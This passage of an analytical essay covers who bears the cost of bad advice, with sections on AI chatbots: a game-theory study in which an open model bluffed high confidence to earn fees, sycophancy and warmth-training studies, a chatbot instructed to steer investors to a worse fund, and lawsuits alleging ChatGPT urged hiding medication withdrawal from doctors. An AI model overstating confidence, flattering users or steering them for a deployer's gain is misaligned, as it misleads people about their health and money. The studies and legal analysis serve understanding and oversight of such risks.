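An instrument can stay accurate after everyone who could be penalized for its errors is gone. A defender of the who-pays test could reply that each of these things had a maker with something to lose. A thermometer's manufacturer can lose sales or be sued, which may be why the thermometer is accurate, and many good instruments do come about this way. But if the manufacturer goes bankrupt tomorrow, the thermometer will still be as accurate as it is today. Similarly, although everyone who could have suffered for the misprints in a hundred-year-old table of logarithms is dead, the table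 is as useful as a new one.

Advisers' track records justify relying on them, whoever is harmed by their mistakes. If an adviser stands to lose from his own mistakes, that is indirect evidence that he is accurate, and it is useful mainly when direct evidence is missing. Once a client knows how often an adviser has been right on questions like hers, learning that he also stands to lose from mistakes should change her estimate of his accuracy very little.

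Whether an adviser loses from its mistakes still matters if conditions may change, because a track record covers only the past. For example, a tide table can become dangerous as a harbour silts up, and a publisher who loses money when ships run aground has a reason to issue a new edition. A user who depends on continued accuracy therefore has to ask who will notice when it declines, and whether they will have a reason to fix it.

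### The better adviser and the better deal

Judging advice by who pays for mistakes also confuses the quality of the advice with the terms on which the client gets it. Suppose two accountants each charge 50 for advice that saves the client 100 in tax if it is right and costs her 900 in penalties if it is wrong. One is right 95% of the time and pays for every error, while the other is right 98% of the time and pays for none.

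| | 95% right, pays for errors | 98% right, pays for none |
|---|---|---|
| **Client's average gain after the fee** | 45 | 30 |
| **Accountant's average profit** | 5 | 50 |
| **Both together** | 50 | 80 |

The second accountant gives better advice, but the client should hire the first because his guarantee is worth more to her than the second's extra accuracy. If the loss were a stroke that money could not make up for, instead of a tax penalty, her average gain would be zero with the first adviser and 30 with the second. She should then choose the more accurate adviser, regardless of who pays for mistakes.

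If she doesn't know either accountant's record, the first accountant's guarantee is good evidence that he is competent, as long as he can pay, she can prove his errors, and the guarantee covers bad advice to do nothing as well as bad advice to act. She should be more careful with an adviser who only takes the same risks as she does. That is some evidence that he is sincere, but the Canadian advisers were sincere too, and their clients would have learned more by comparing their returns with those of a cheap index fund.

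## Do AI providers gain when their systems sound surer or more agreeable than they should?

A chatbot's provider seldom bears the consequences of the chatbot's mistakes, but it earns money only while people keep using the chatbot. If users return because the answers were right, the provider has a good reason to make the chatbot accurate and clear about uncertainty. But the provider may earn more from worse advice if users return because the chatbot sounded confident or agreed with them.

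### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing to send it and the receiver can't verify it before acting. A chatbot's "I'm 95% sure" fits this description, since it is as easy to produce as "I'm 60% sure". Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such messages convey less information as the sender's and receiver's interests diverge, until the receiver may as well ignore them. Suppose the woman will stop taking her medicine only if the chatbot claims to be at least 90% sure, and its provider sells a rival treatment. The provider would want the chatbot to claim 95% whatever the facts, so she could learn nothing from the claim.

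Sobel showed in 1985 that repeated dealings can encourage honesty, because an adviser may tell the truth now to build credibility for later. But credibility is also useful to an adviser who means to mislead, since people don't act on advice from someone they distrust.

### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) applies both ideas to AI. A user has a series of tasks, such as features to add to a program. She can do each one herself, which takes effort e and always succeeds, or pay a fee c to an AI agent, which may fail. Success is worth r to her. The agent knows its chance of success, p, and states its confidence before she decides. If she delegates, it earns the fee whether or not it succeeds.

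Delegating is worth rp − c to her on average, and doing the task herself is worth r − e, so she should delegate when

p > 1 − (e − c)/r.

With r = 100, e = 60 and c = 20, the right-hand side is 0.6, the same as the reliance threshold. Her fallback is worth 40, a delegated success 80 and a delegated failure −20, so B is 40, L is 60, and L/(L + B) is 0.6. The agent earns 20 from any task she delegates, however unlikely it is to succeed, so the agent's threshold is zero.

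In the game, the agent has an 85% chance of success on easy tasks and a 15% chance on hard ones, and it can report only high or low confidence. Some agents always report honestly, while strategic agents report whatever earns them most. The table shows how the user fares if half the tasks are easy and the strategic agents always report high confidence.

| | Tasks she delegates | Chance of success after a high report | Her average gain per task from having the agent |
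|---|---|---|---|
| **All agents honest** | 50% | 85% | 12.50 |
| **Half honest, half strategic** | 75% | 62% | 1.25 |
| **All agents strategic** | none | 50% | 0 |

If half the agents are strategic, she loses nine-tenths of the benefit she would have gained from honest agents. If all of them are strategic, she learns nothing from their reports and does everything herself.

Arghal and colleagues prove that complete honesty can't last in this game, even though users can drop agents that fail. Suppose every agent reported honestly and the user knew it. She would take each high report to mean an easy task, and because easy tasks still fail 15% of the time, she would blame any failure on bad luck. An agent with a hard task could then report high confidence, collect its 20 and lose no trust when it failed. Honest reporting by everyone is therefore not an equilibrium, meaning a state where nobody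 can gain by changing only their own behaviour.

A suspicious user can make bluffing less profitable. Suppose she would leave for good after one failure, and she has one more task worth a fee of 20. Bluffing on a hard task earns the agent 20 now but carries an 85% chance of losing the later fee, an average loss of 17, so bluffing is still profitable. With ten more fees at stake, the average loss would be 170, and the agent should bluff less often. It shouldn't stop, because if no agent ever bluffed, the user would go back to blaming failures on bad luck. An agent whose reputation is good enough to survive a failure does best to bluff every time.

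Refunding the fee after a failure wouldn't stop the bluffing. Some attempts at hard tasks succeed, so a bluff would still earn 3 on average. A refund plus a penalty of 4 would make bluffing unprofitable.

Arghal and colleagues prove their results for two rounds, with the second representing all later rounds. A longer record makes bluffing easier to spot. Over 30 delegated tasks, an honest agent would fail four or five times, while one that claimed high confidence on everything would fail about 15 times. A user who counted the failures could tell the two agents apart, but not after a single failure.

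### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, choose the agent's report about 4,000 times. They told it the true chance of success each time, so a false report couldn't come from misjudging that chance. The model reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and on 56% of the hard ones, which it had been told it would probably fail.

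They calculate that a user who took these reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could gain by delegating to honest agents. Even if she knew exactly how often the model bluffed, 71% of that loss would remain, because she still couldn't tell which of its high reports were bluffs.

In a second test, the model answered real multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its own chance of being right. When the researchers asked only for an answer and a confidence, its average confidence was 82% and it was right 73% of the time. When they added the game and its fee to the prompt, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 19. Of the answers given with at least 90% confidence, 87% were right without the game and 74% with it. Someone with a reliance threshold of 0.8 should have followed those answers without the game and rejected them with it,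 but the stated confidence was nearly the same in both cases.

In the first test, the researchers' prompt told the model that it was "strategic", that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its fees. The experiment shows that a language model can work out that bluffing raises its fees and will often bluff when its instructions reward it, but not that a chatbot bluffs without being given that goal. The researchers also tested only one model and used a formula in place of a human user. With other wordings of the prompt, the model bluffed on up to 86% of hard tasks, and the calculated loss rose to as much as 85%.

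Most providers don't earn a fee for each answer that someone acts on. A subscriber pays the same each month however many questions she asks, and the provider pays for the computing power each answer uses. The provider needs her to renew, which depends on how she feels about the answers. This incentive can affect the chatbot through training. Developers often train a model to produce more of the kind of answers that people rate highly. If people prefer confident or flattering answers, the model will learn to give them, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

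### Answers people like

People seem to prefer flattering answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models, most of them from the GPT-4o generation, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose writers had described a dispute and asked whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged that all of these writers were, but the models endorsed their behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

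An endorsement from such a model is weak evidence that the user is in the right. Even if the model endorsed everyone who was in the right, its endorsement would only about double the odds. A user who thought she had a 50% chance of being in the right should raise that to about 66%.

In the most realistic of the three experiments that followed, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some had a sycophantic chatbot that endorsed their behaviour, and others had one that disapproved of it. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. Across all three experiments, with 2,405 participants, people rated sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. Participants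 often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair".

This is fairly good evidence that a provider could gain from sycophancy, but it comes from what people said straight after one conversation, not from whether they came back or paid. Cheng and colleagues also compared approval only with disapproval, leaving out a neutral chatbot because they found that people often took neutral answers as approval. A tactful chatbot that raised the other person's side might have pleased people as much as the sycophantic one did. Some people in the live chats were probably in the right about their conflict, and in those cases the sycophantic chatbot gave the better answer.

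For a provider, a chatbot that agrees too readily may be safer than one that sounds too sure. A user who is confidently given code that doesn't run will find out that the chatbot was wrong. But if it wrongly takes her side in a quarrel with her sister, she may never find out, because there is rarely proof of who was at fault, and in the meantime she likes the chatbot better.

### Friendlier and less accurate

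Providers may also make a chatbot less accurate by accident when they make it friendlier for good reasons. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, on about 3,700 replies they had rewritten in a warmer style, intending to keep the content unchanged. They then tested the models on trivia, medical knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

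| | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| **All questions, nothing added** | 7.4 |
| **Medical questions, nothing added** | 8.6 |
| **User says she is sad** | 11.9 |
| **User states a wrong belief** | 11.0 |
| **User states a wrong belief and an emotion** | 12.1 |

The woman could easily write a message like those in the last row, saying that the pills are making her miserable and that she thinks it is safe to stop. If she is wrong, a warm model is especially likely to agree with her.

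Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, to check that the extra training itself hadn't caused the errors. These models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth, but the comparison makes warmth the most likely cause of the errors. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it to be, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

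All the warm models except the smallest did as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. A provider that relied on those tests would not have noticed the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues are unsure how far their results apply to commercial chatbots, which may go through more elaborate training. They also didn't ask whether users preferred the warm models, so their study shows a possible drawback of pleasing users, but not that providers gain from it.

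### A chatbot that works for a bank

A company can also instruct its chatbot to recommend a particular product. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, ran an experiment at the University of Bayreuth with 3,700 online participants, of whom 2,300 acted as investors. Each investor decided how much of a virtual income to pay into an index fund in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. Fund A took 2 from each payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B took 6 and 3%.

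Suppose an investor pays in 100 each time. She keeps 98 × 0.91, or about 89, of each payment with fund A and 94 × 0.97, or about 91, with fund B. Growth multiplies both amounts equally, so fund B is better for her whatever the index does. Fund A is better for payments of 66 or less. So one fund was the right choice for each investor, regardless of her attitude to risk.

Some investors chose a fund alone, while others first talked to GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, or to a human adviser. The researchers randomly selected which fund each adviser would promote. They instructed the chatbot to promote that fund and offered the human advisers £2.50 if the investor chose it. The table shows the percentage of investors who chose the better fund, which was 63.7% without advice.

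| | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot with no stated owner** | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| **Chatbot from the investor's bank** | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| **Amateur human adviser** | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| **Professional financial adviser** | 82.2% | 38.4% |

When the researchers asked the chatbot to pick the better fund without promoting either, it was right 99% of the time, so its bad advice came from its instructions rather than an inability to identify the better fund. It was clearly more persuasive than the amateurs. The comparison with professionals is less certain because only 200 investors talked to a professional.

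Knowing more about investing didn't protect people from bad advice. Among investors who paid in 67 or more, 88% picked the better fund without advice, but only 48% did when the bank's chatbot promoted the worse one.

The bank's customers knew that another participant, who represented the bank, would earn a bonus depending on their choice. Knowing this made no measurable difference, but the warning didn't tell them which fund earned the bonus, so they couldn't know which way to correct the advice. A clearer warning might work better.

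Investors also had little reason to calculate carefully. Under the experiment's rules, someone who paid in 100 each period lost only about 6 pence on average by choosing the worse fund. People may take more care with a pension, but a small difference in annual fees is easy to overlook there too, and over thirty years it can take a large part of the savings.

Greubel and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 that are relevant to advertising. In one, by Salvi and others, persuasive chatbots led people to choose sponsored products more often, and disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect. The other found that language models given commercial incentives could favour more expensive sponsored products or obscure the conflict of interest.

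Advertising in a conversation could be harder to resist than an ordinary advertisement because it looks like advice and gives reasons that fit the user's question. Those reasons may even be true. For example, a chatbot promoting fund A to someone who pays in 100 can truthfully say that the fund charges a third as much per payment.

These experiments show what a company could do with a chatbot, but they don't measure how often companies do it. Users usually can't see the instructions behind a chatbot's answers, so they would struggle to tell whether a company had done this. In De Silva's simulation, chatbots recommended particular companies' funds without being asked, but a model could learn to do that from its training text without anyone having paid for it.

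### When mistakes cost the provider customers

Providers also have reasons to make their chatbots honest. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o personality update because it had made the model more sycophantic, a case that Ibrahim and colleagues cite. In published documents, both OpenAI and Anthropic ask their models not to overstate their confidence. Providers that want to sell to businesses have a further reason, because a software company can see within minutes whether a program runs, try several models on the same tasks and move a large contract to the best one.

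Whether the risk of losing customers outweighs the gain from a bluff depends on how likely customers are to discover a failure. In the earlier example, a bluff on a hard task earns 20 and has an 85% chance of failing. Suppose the user would otherwise pay ten more fees of 20, but leaves for good if she discovers a failure.

| Chance that she discovers a failure | Average loss of later fees | Gain from the bluff |
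|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 170 | 20 |
| **50%** | 85 | 20 |
| **5%** | 8.50 | 20 |

A provider gains from bluffing if the user would discover fewer than about 12% of failures. Users often discover failures in software, but they may discover few in much of the advice they get about health, money and personal life. People seldom find out that their pills were unnecessary or their fund was a poor one.

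A user who leaves after one failure is also stricter than is good for her, because she will sometimes drop an honest adviser that was unlucky. But if she is more forgiving, bluffing becomes less risky for the provider. Leaving punishes the provider only if she has a better alternative. If every chatbot flatters its users, a person who notices has little reason to switch.

The prospect of repeat business protects users even less from sycophancy than from overconfidence. Overstating confidence benefits the provider now but may drive customers away later, so a provider that cares about future revenue should avoid it. But if people return to a chatbot because it agreed with them, that same concern makes sycophancy more attractive. OpenAI withdrew its update, which shows that users and the press can punish blatant flattery. Milder flattery, like the kind Cheng and colleagues' participants mistook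 for fairness, is much less likely to cause a scandal.

Business clients don't always want what the user wants, either. They punish the errors that cost them money, which may not be the ones that cost their customers money. A hospital that has to treat the patients its chatbot misleads will want accurate advice. But a bank that earns more from the worse fund would welcome a chatbot like the one in the Bayreuth experiment, and might move its contract away from a provider whose model refused to promote that fund.

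Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will reduce sycophancy, and suggest that regulators could require tests for it before a model is released. Such tests could expose errors that individual users would never discover, and let buyers compare models without first being misled by them. Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that the test questions should resemble those real users ask, including users who are sad and users already convinced of a wrong answer.

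## Who pays today when AI advice does harm?

People who lose money or health by following a chatbot's advice bear the loss themselves unless an insurer or a company compensates them or a court orders someone to. Providers write their consumer contracts to leave the loss with the user. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined the terms of six services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, as they stood in November 2025. None of the providers promised accurate answers, even to paying customers, and all disclaimed warranties.

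### What users agree to

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, people use ChatGPT's answers at their "sole risk" and agree not to treat them as a substitute for professional advice. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users should not rely on any answer without independently confirming it, and may not rely on Claude at all to buy or sell securities. Microsoft (2025) describes Copilot in its terms as "for entertainment purposes only", but has since confirmed that this wording needs updating, according to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms*.

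The companies also limit what they will pay. OpenAI's limit is the user's fees for the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is greater, and Anthropic's is six months' fees or $100. *Aggregate Liability Cap ($200)*, from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, gives Google's limit as 12 months' fees or $200. Suppose the woman with the medicine pays $20 a month for a chatbot and her hospital stay costs $30,000. Under these limits she could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or Google and $120 from Anthropic, less than 1% of the bill. With OpenAI, she would normally have to bring her claim individually before a private arbitrator, unless it was small enough for a small-claims court or she had opted out of arbitration in time.

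She might even owe the provider money. Users of Claude and Copilot agree to indemnify the provider, which means covering its costs if their use of the chatbot leads someone else to make a claim. If the woman had a seizure at the wheel and injured a stranger, who then sued Anthropic or Microsoft, the company could try to make her cover its costs. OpenAI asks only businesses to agree to this.

Telling users to confirm every answer is poor guidance, because someone who followed it literally would check a restaurant recommendation as carefully as a drug dose. Few people will do that, so the instruction probably helps the provider argue afterwards that the user was careless more than it prevents mistakes.

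Courts may not enforce all of these terms, and the stranger on the road never accepted any. EU law's examples of potentially unfair terms include those that exclude a business's liability for a consumer's death or injury. UK law doesn't let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. In California, a company can't use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury.

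Business customers get more protection, but mainly against copyright claims. In 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to defend paying business customers if copyright holders sued them over a model's output. These promises don't cover wrong advice. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make the customer solely responsible for judging whether an answer is accurate enough for its purpose. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, clinicians who use ChatGPT for Healthcare should always verify its information and exercise their own judgement. A hospital or airline that builds on one of these models should therefore expect to pay for the model's mistakes itself.

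### The airline that blamed its chatbot

A customer has a better chance against a company that uses a chatbot to serve its own customers. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied in time, but got no refund.

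Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that reasonable reliance on the statement caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a website against another.

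Air Canada also claimed that its contract with passengers protected it, but this defence failed because the airline never produced the relevant clause. A company that did produce such a clause might do better.

Rivers found that the two flights should have cost C$979.48 with taxes and charges. He awarded C$812.02, made up of the C$650.88 difference from the price paid, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. Such an award is meant to put the claimant where they would have been without the false statement, much as L measures a loss against the fallback. Strictly, Moffatt's fallback was to stay at home, since Rivers accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the full price. Rivers used the simpler comparison with the discounted fare.

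The facts favoured the customer. An airline is the authority on its own fares, Moffatt had a screenshot, and the loss was easy to calculate. The case would have been much harder to win if the chatbot had wrongly told a passenger with a heart condition that it was safe to fly. Business Law Today also points out that the ruling isn't a court decision, and other tribunals don't have to follow it.

It took Moffatt 15 months to recover about C$650 of losses. If only one misled customer in twenty went to that trouble, an airline would bear roughly 5% of the losses its chatbot caused.

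California has since ruled out one version of Air Canada's argument. Under AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a company that develops, modifies or uses an AI system cannot defend itself by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously.

### Suing the provider

Several families are trying to make OpenAI pay for harm that followed conversations with ChatGPT. Their allegations are unproven.

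In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI sued over California teen’s death*. Duffy (2025), in *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on his suicide*, reports their claim that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, advised him on methods and urged him to keep his thoughts from his family. They sued under product liability, for defective design and inadequate warnings, and for negligence and unfair business practices. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. In its formal answer that November, it denied causing the death, blamed misuse of ChatGPT, and said the chatbot had directed Adam to help more than 100 times.

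On 27 October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI in a case that closely resembles the medicine example. According to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death*, Wan was about to look for a new job and worried that her epilepsy drug was affecting her speech. Her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for stopping the drug within weeks, advised her to hide this from her doctors, and explained away symptoms that may have been signs of seizures. She died in February 2026. A test after her death found the drug at about a fifth of the lowest level that normally works.

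Rai reports in *Chinese parents sue OpenAI over daughter's death linked to ChatGPT advice* that Wan's neurologist said he would never have recommended stopping a drug that was controlling her seizures. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used GPT-4o, which it withdrew from ChatGPT the day after her death. It also said newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help.

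Wan's parents also claim that OpenAI enforces its limits on reproducing copyrighted text more strictly than its limits on medical advice. That would fit OpenAI's incentives. Copyright holders are often large companies that can afford to sue, and OpenAI has promised to cover copyright claims against its business customers, but it has tried to make users bear the cost of bad medical advice.

Other suits are under way. The Hans India's *Parents sue OpenAI, allege ChatGPT urged daughter to stop epilepsy medication* reports seven that other families filed in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions that ChatGPT allegedly reinforced. Sen's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* describes a July 2026 suit by a Florida pastor, who alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking care before he had a life-threatening blood clot in his lung.

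### Proving that the advice did it

A claimant has to show that the harm probably wouldn't have happened without the advice. Wan already had her own reason for wanting to stop the drug, so OpenAI could argue that she would have stopped anyway. Her parents can reply that a firm warning might have changed her mind any time she raised concerns about the plan with ChatGPT. She did so at least 158 times, according to the New York Times, which reviewed more than 270,000 of her messages. Few patients have such a complete record of what a human adviser told them, so these cases should be easier to prove than most disputes over spoken advice.

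Proof is harder when the illness could have returned anyway. Suppose stopping a medicine raises the chance of going to hospital from 10% to 18%. Of every 18 people who stop and go to hospital, 8 go because they stopped. If nothing distinguishes those 8 from the other 10, none of the 18 can show that stopping was more likely than not the cause, and the adviser pays nothing. If stopping raises the chance to 25% instead, 15 of every 25 go because they stopped. All 25 can then show that stopping was more likely than not the cause, and the adviser pays them all, including the 10 who would have gone to hospital anyway.

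The user usually also has to show that it was reasonable to rely on the advice. Moffatt could do this easily, but someone who has agreed not to rely on a chatbot will find it harder. The woman with the medicine might also struggle, because with so much at risk it would be unreasonable to stop taking it without checking the advice. If judges always dismissed claims for such carelessness, users would be least protected when they had the most to lose. In negligence cases, however, most American states reduce an injured person's damages for her own carelessness instead of automatically rejecting her claim.

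Disclaimers have helped OpenAI defeat one claim. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, and a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the warnings meant that a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken the statement as fact. The journalist quickly found out it was false, and Walters suffered no real harm, so the case is a weak guide to what would happen if someone believed an answer and was injured as a result.

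### A mushroom book or a compass?

American law has long protected publishers of wrong information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had picked and eaten poisonous mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their claim against the publisher. It held that product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it, and that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts. The judges feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas.

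The same judges accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass. They suggested software that fails to do what it was designed for might be a product too.

A chatbot resembles both the book and the chart. It supplies ideas in ordinary language, and many of its answers could have come from an encyclopedia. But Putnam didn't write or edit the mushroom book, while OpenAI builds and trains the system that writes the answers. A chatbot can also recommend a schedule to a particular patient and reassure her when she reports confusion, which an encyclopedia can't do. These differences make the publisher's defence look weak for individual medical advice, though stronger for general explanations.

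Courts have given only early signs of which comparison they prefer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother who blamed Character.AI's chatbot for her son's suicide pursue a product-liability claim against the company. The claim could cover the app's design but not the ideas it expressed. She had also sued Google, and both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed that distinction in her case.

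### New rules in Europe and the United States

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes companies liable for damage caused by defective products that they place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, even if the company supplies it free of charge as part of its business. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. A company can't limit this liability in its terms.

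The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses. A European harmed by following a chatbot's wrong advice to stop her medicine might therefore have a claim, but one who lost his savings on its investment advice would have to rely on other laws.

Even the medical claim isn't certain, because the directive excludes information as such. In a 2021 case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product. An AI provider will probably argue that a wrong answer is information too, and a claimant will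 reply that the defect is in the software that produced it. A single wrong answer also doesn't prove that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

American states have concentrated on chatbots that act as professionals. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI systems from implying that they have a licence to practise health care. But a fine doesn't compensate a patient who was harmed. Legislators in New York introduced a broader bill in 2025 that would let people sue a chatbot's owner for advice that only a licensed professional may give, even if they had been told that they were talking to a machine.

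### Insurance

An insurer may pay part of the loss. The woman's health insurance covers some of her hospital bill whoever was at fault, and a doctor's malpractice insurance may compensate a patient the doctor misled after consulting an AI system. Neither was designed for AI advice, and some insurers are now limiting their cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that insurers can add to general business policies to exclude harm from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much wider exclusion for professional-liability policies, which would apply to almost any use of AI. A client could win a case against an adviser with such a policy and still not be paid, if the adviser didn't have the money.

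Insurers have good reason to worry about many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, rarely more than 130, and can set its premiums accordingly. If all 10,000 companies use the same model and one bad update could mislead all their customers, the insurer might instead have no claims in 99 years out of 100 and owe $1 billion in the other. The average is $10 million a year in both cases, but only a very large insurer could survive the bad year.

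In 2025 a start-up called Armilla began selling specialist insurance, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did at the outset. For example, a policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but the company that bought the policy would still have to pay for the 5% of errors it already knew about. Such insurance gives an outsider a reason to test the system, which could help users even if they never make a claim.

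### Should providers pay more?

The provider is usually in the best position to prevent errors. It can test a model on thousands of questions and correct a dangerous answer for everyone, while each user sees only her own conversations. It can also spread the remaining losses across all subscribers. If one subscriber in 10,000 loses $60,000 each year, full compensation would add 50 cents a month to each subscription, and most people would probably pay that to avoid a small chance of such a large loss.

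The main objection to making a provider pay for harm is that it may stop giving useful advice if it doesn't share in the benefits. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about their health. Its advice leaves 990 of them better off by 10 each and the other 10 worse off by 500 each. Together they gain 9,900 and lose 5,000, a net benefit of 4,900. But if the provider earns 1 from each user and pays for all the harm, it takes in 1,000 and pays out 5,000. It will withdraw the service, and users as a group will lose the net benefit.

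The result changes if the provider can cheaply identify the dangerous answers. Suppose that spending 400 on better safeguards would prevent nine of the ten injuries. Without liability, the provider has little financial reason to buy the safeguards because they bring in no income. With liability, it would keep the service, spend 400 on safeguards and pay 500 for the remaining injury, leaving a profit of 100. Much of the disagreement about liability is therefore about how well providers can separate harmful advice from helpful advice, which probably differs by subject. A request for help in stopping an epilepsy drug without a doctor's knowledge is easy to recognise as dangerous, but a slightly unsuitable pension recommendation is harder to detect.

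Wan's parents want OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving medical advice, rather than rely on warnings that users can override. That would have prevented the advice they describe, but it would also stop the chatbot from telling someone with chest pain to go to hospital. People who can't afford a doctor would lose the most. A narrower rule could hold AI providers responsible for advice to stop or change prescribed treatment, but leave them free to recommend seeking care. It would still penalise only one kind of error, so it could encourage the same defensive caution as malpractice law, though on a narrower range of questions.

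Negligence rules fall between strict liability, under which the provider pays for every harmful error, and leaving every loss with the user. A provider that had tested its model properly and responded to known problems would owe nothing for the errors that remained. Providers would have less reason to withhold advice than under strict liability, but people injured by those errors would bear their own losses. Judges would also have to decide how much testing is enough for a technology that changes every few months.

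Full compensation could make users less careful too. The woman would have less reason to ring a pharmacist if she knew the provider would pay for any mistake, although few people would risk a stroke just because they expected damages. The effect is more likely when only money is at stake, because compensation can then make up the whole loss.

### A duty of loyalty

A fiduciary must put another person's interests before their own, as a trustee must for a beneficiary. In the United States, registered investment advisers already have this duty, including companies that give advice through software. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that online companies should owe similar duties to people whose personal information they hold. Such a duty would forbid a chatbot's provider or deployer from steering users towards worse products, even with true statements. The bank in the Bayreuth experiment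 would breach it by having its chatbot promote the worse fund.

A duty of loyalty could also help users who never notice their losses. Courts can often make a disloyal fiduciary hand over its profit without requiring the client to prove how much she lost. For an investor who lost a little each year to higher fees, that remedy is much more useful than suing for the difference.

However, loyalty doesn't make an adviser competent. The Canadian advisers who bought bad funds for themselves as well as for their clients would have passed most tests of loyalty. Fiduciaries usually have a duty of care as well, and a user who received sincere but wrong advice would have to rely on that duty and face the same problems of proof as in an ordinary negligence case. In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposal, arguing that a company can't easily be loyal to its users if its profits depend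 on exploiting them. That is a serious problem for a chatbot funded by advertising, but less so for one funded by subscriptions.

AI providers haven't volunteered to act as fiduciaries. Anthropic bans users from relying on Claude for investment decisions because the company isn't a registered adviser. Loyal Agents, a project that classifies AI companies' terms, found no clause in Anthropic's consumer terms that expressly rules out fiduciary duties, but its absence doesn't create them.

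### Where the loss ends up

The table shows who usually bears the loss in North America when someone acts on wrong advice. In the EU, the new directive may make the provider bear the loss for some injuries in the first column.

| | Free chatbot | Company's service bot | Professional using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Injury to the person advised** | The user and her health insurer, unless she wins a lawsuit against the provider | The customer, unless she proves that the company was careless | The patient, unless she proves malpractice; the doctor's insurer may then pay |
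| **Money lost by the person advised** | The user, who can recover about $100 or $200 at most if the provider's terms hold | The company, if the customer claims and her reliance was reasonable; otherwise the customer | The client, unless she proves malpractice and the professional or an insurer can pay |
| **Harm to someone else** | The injured person, who may sue the user or the provider | The injured person, who may sue the company | The injured person; in court cases, a judge may order the lawyer to pay some of the costs |
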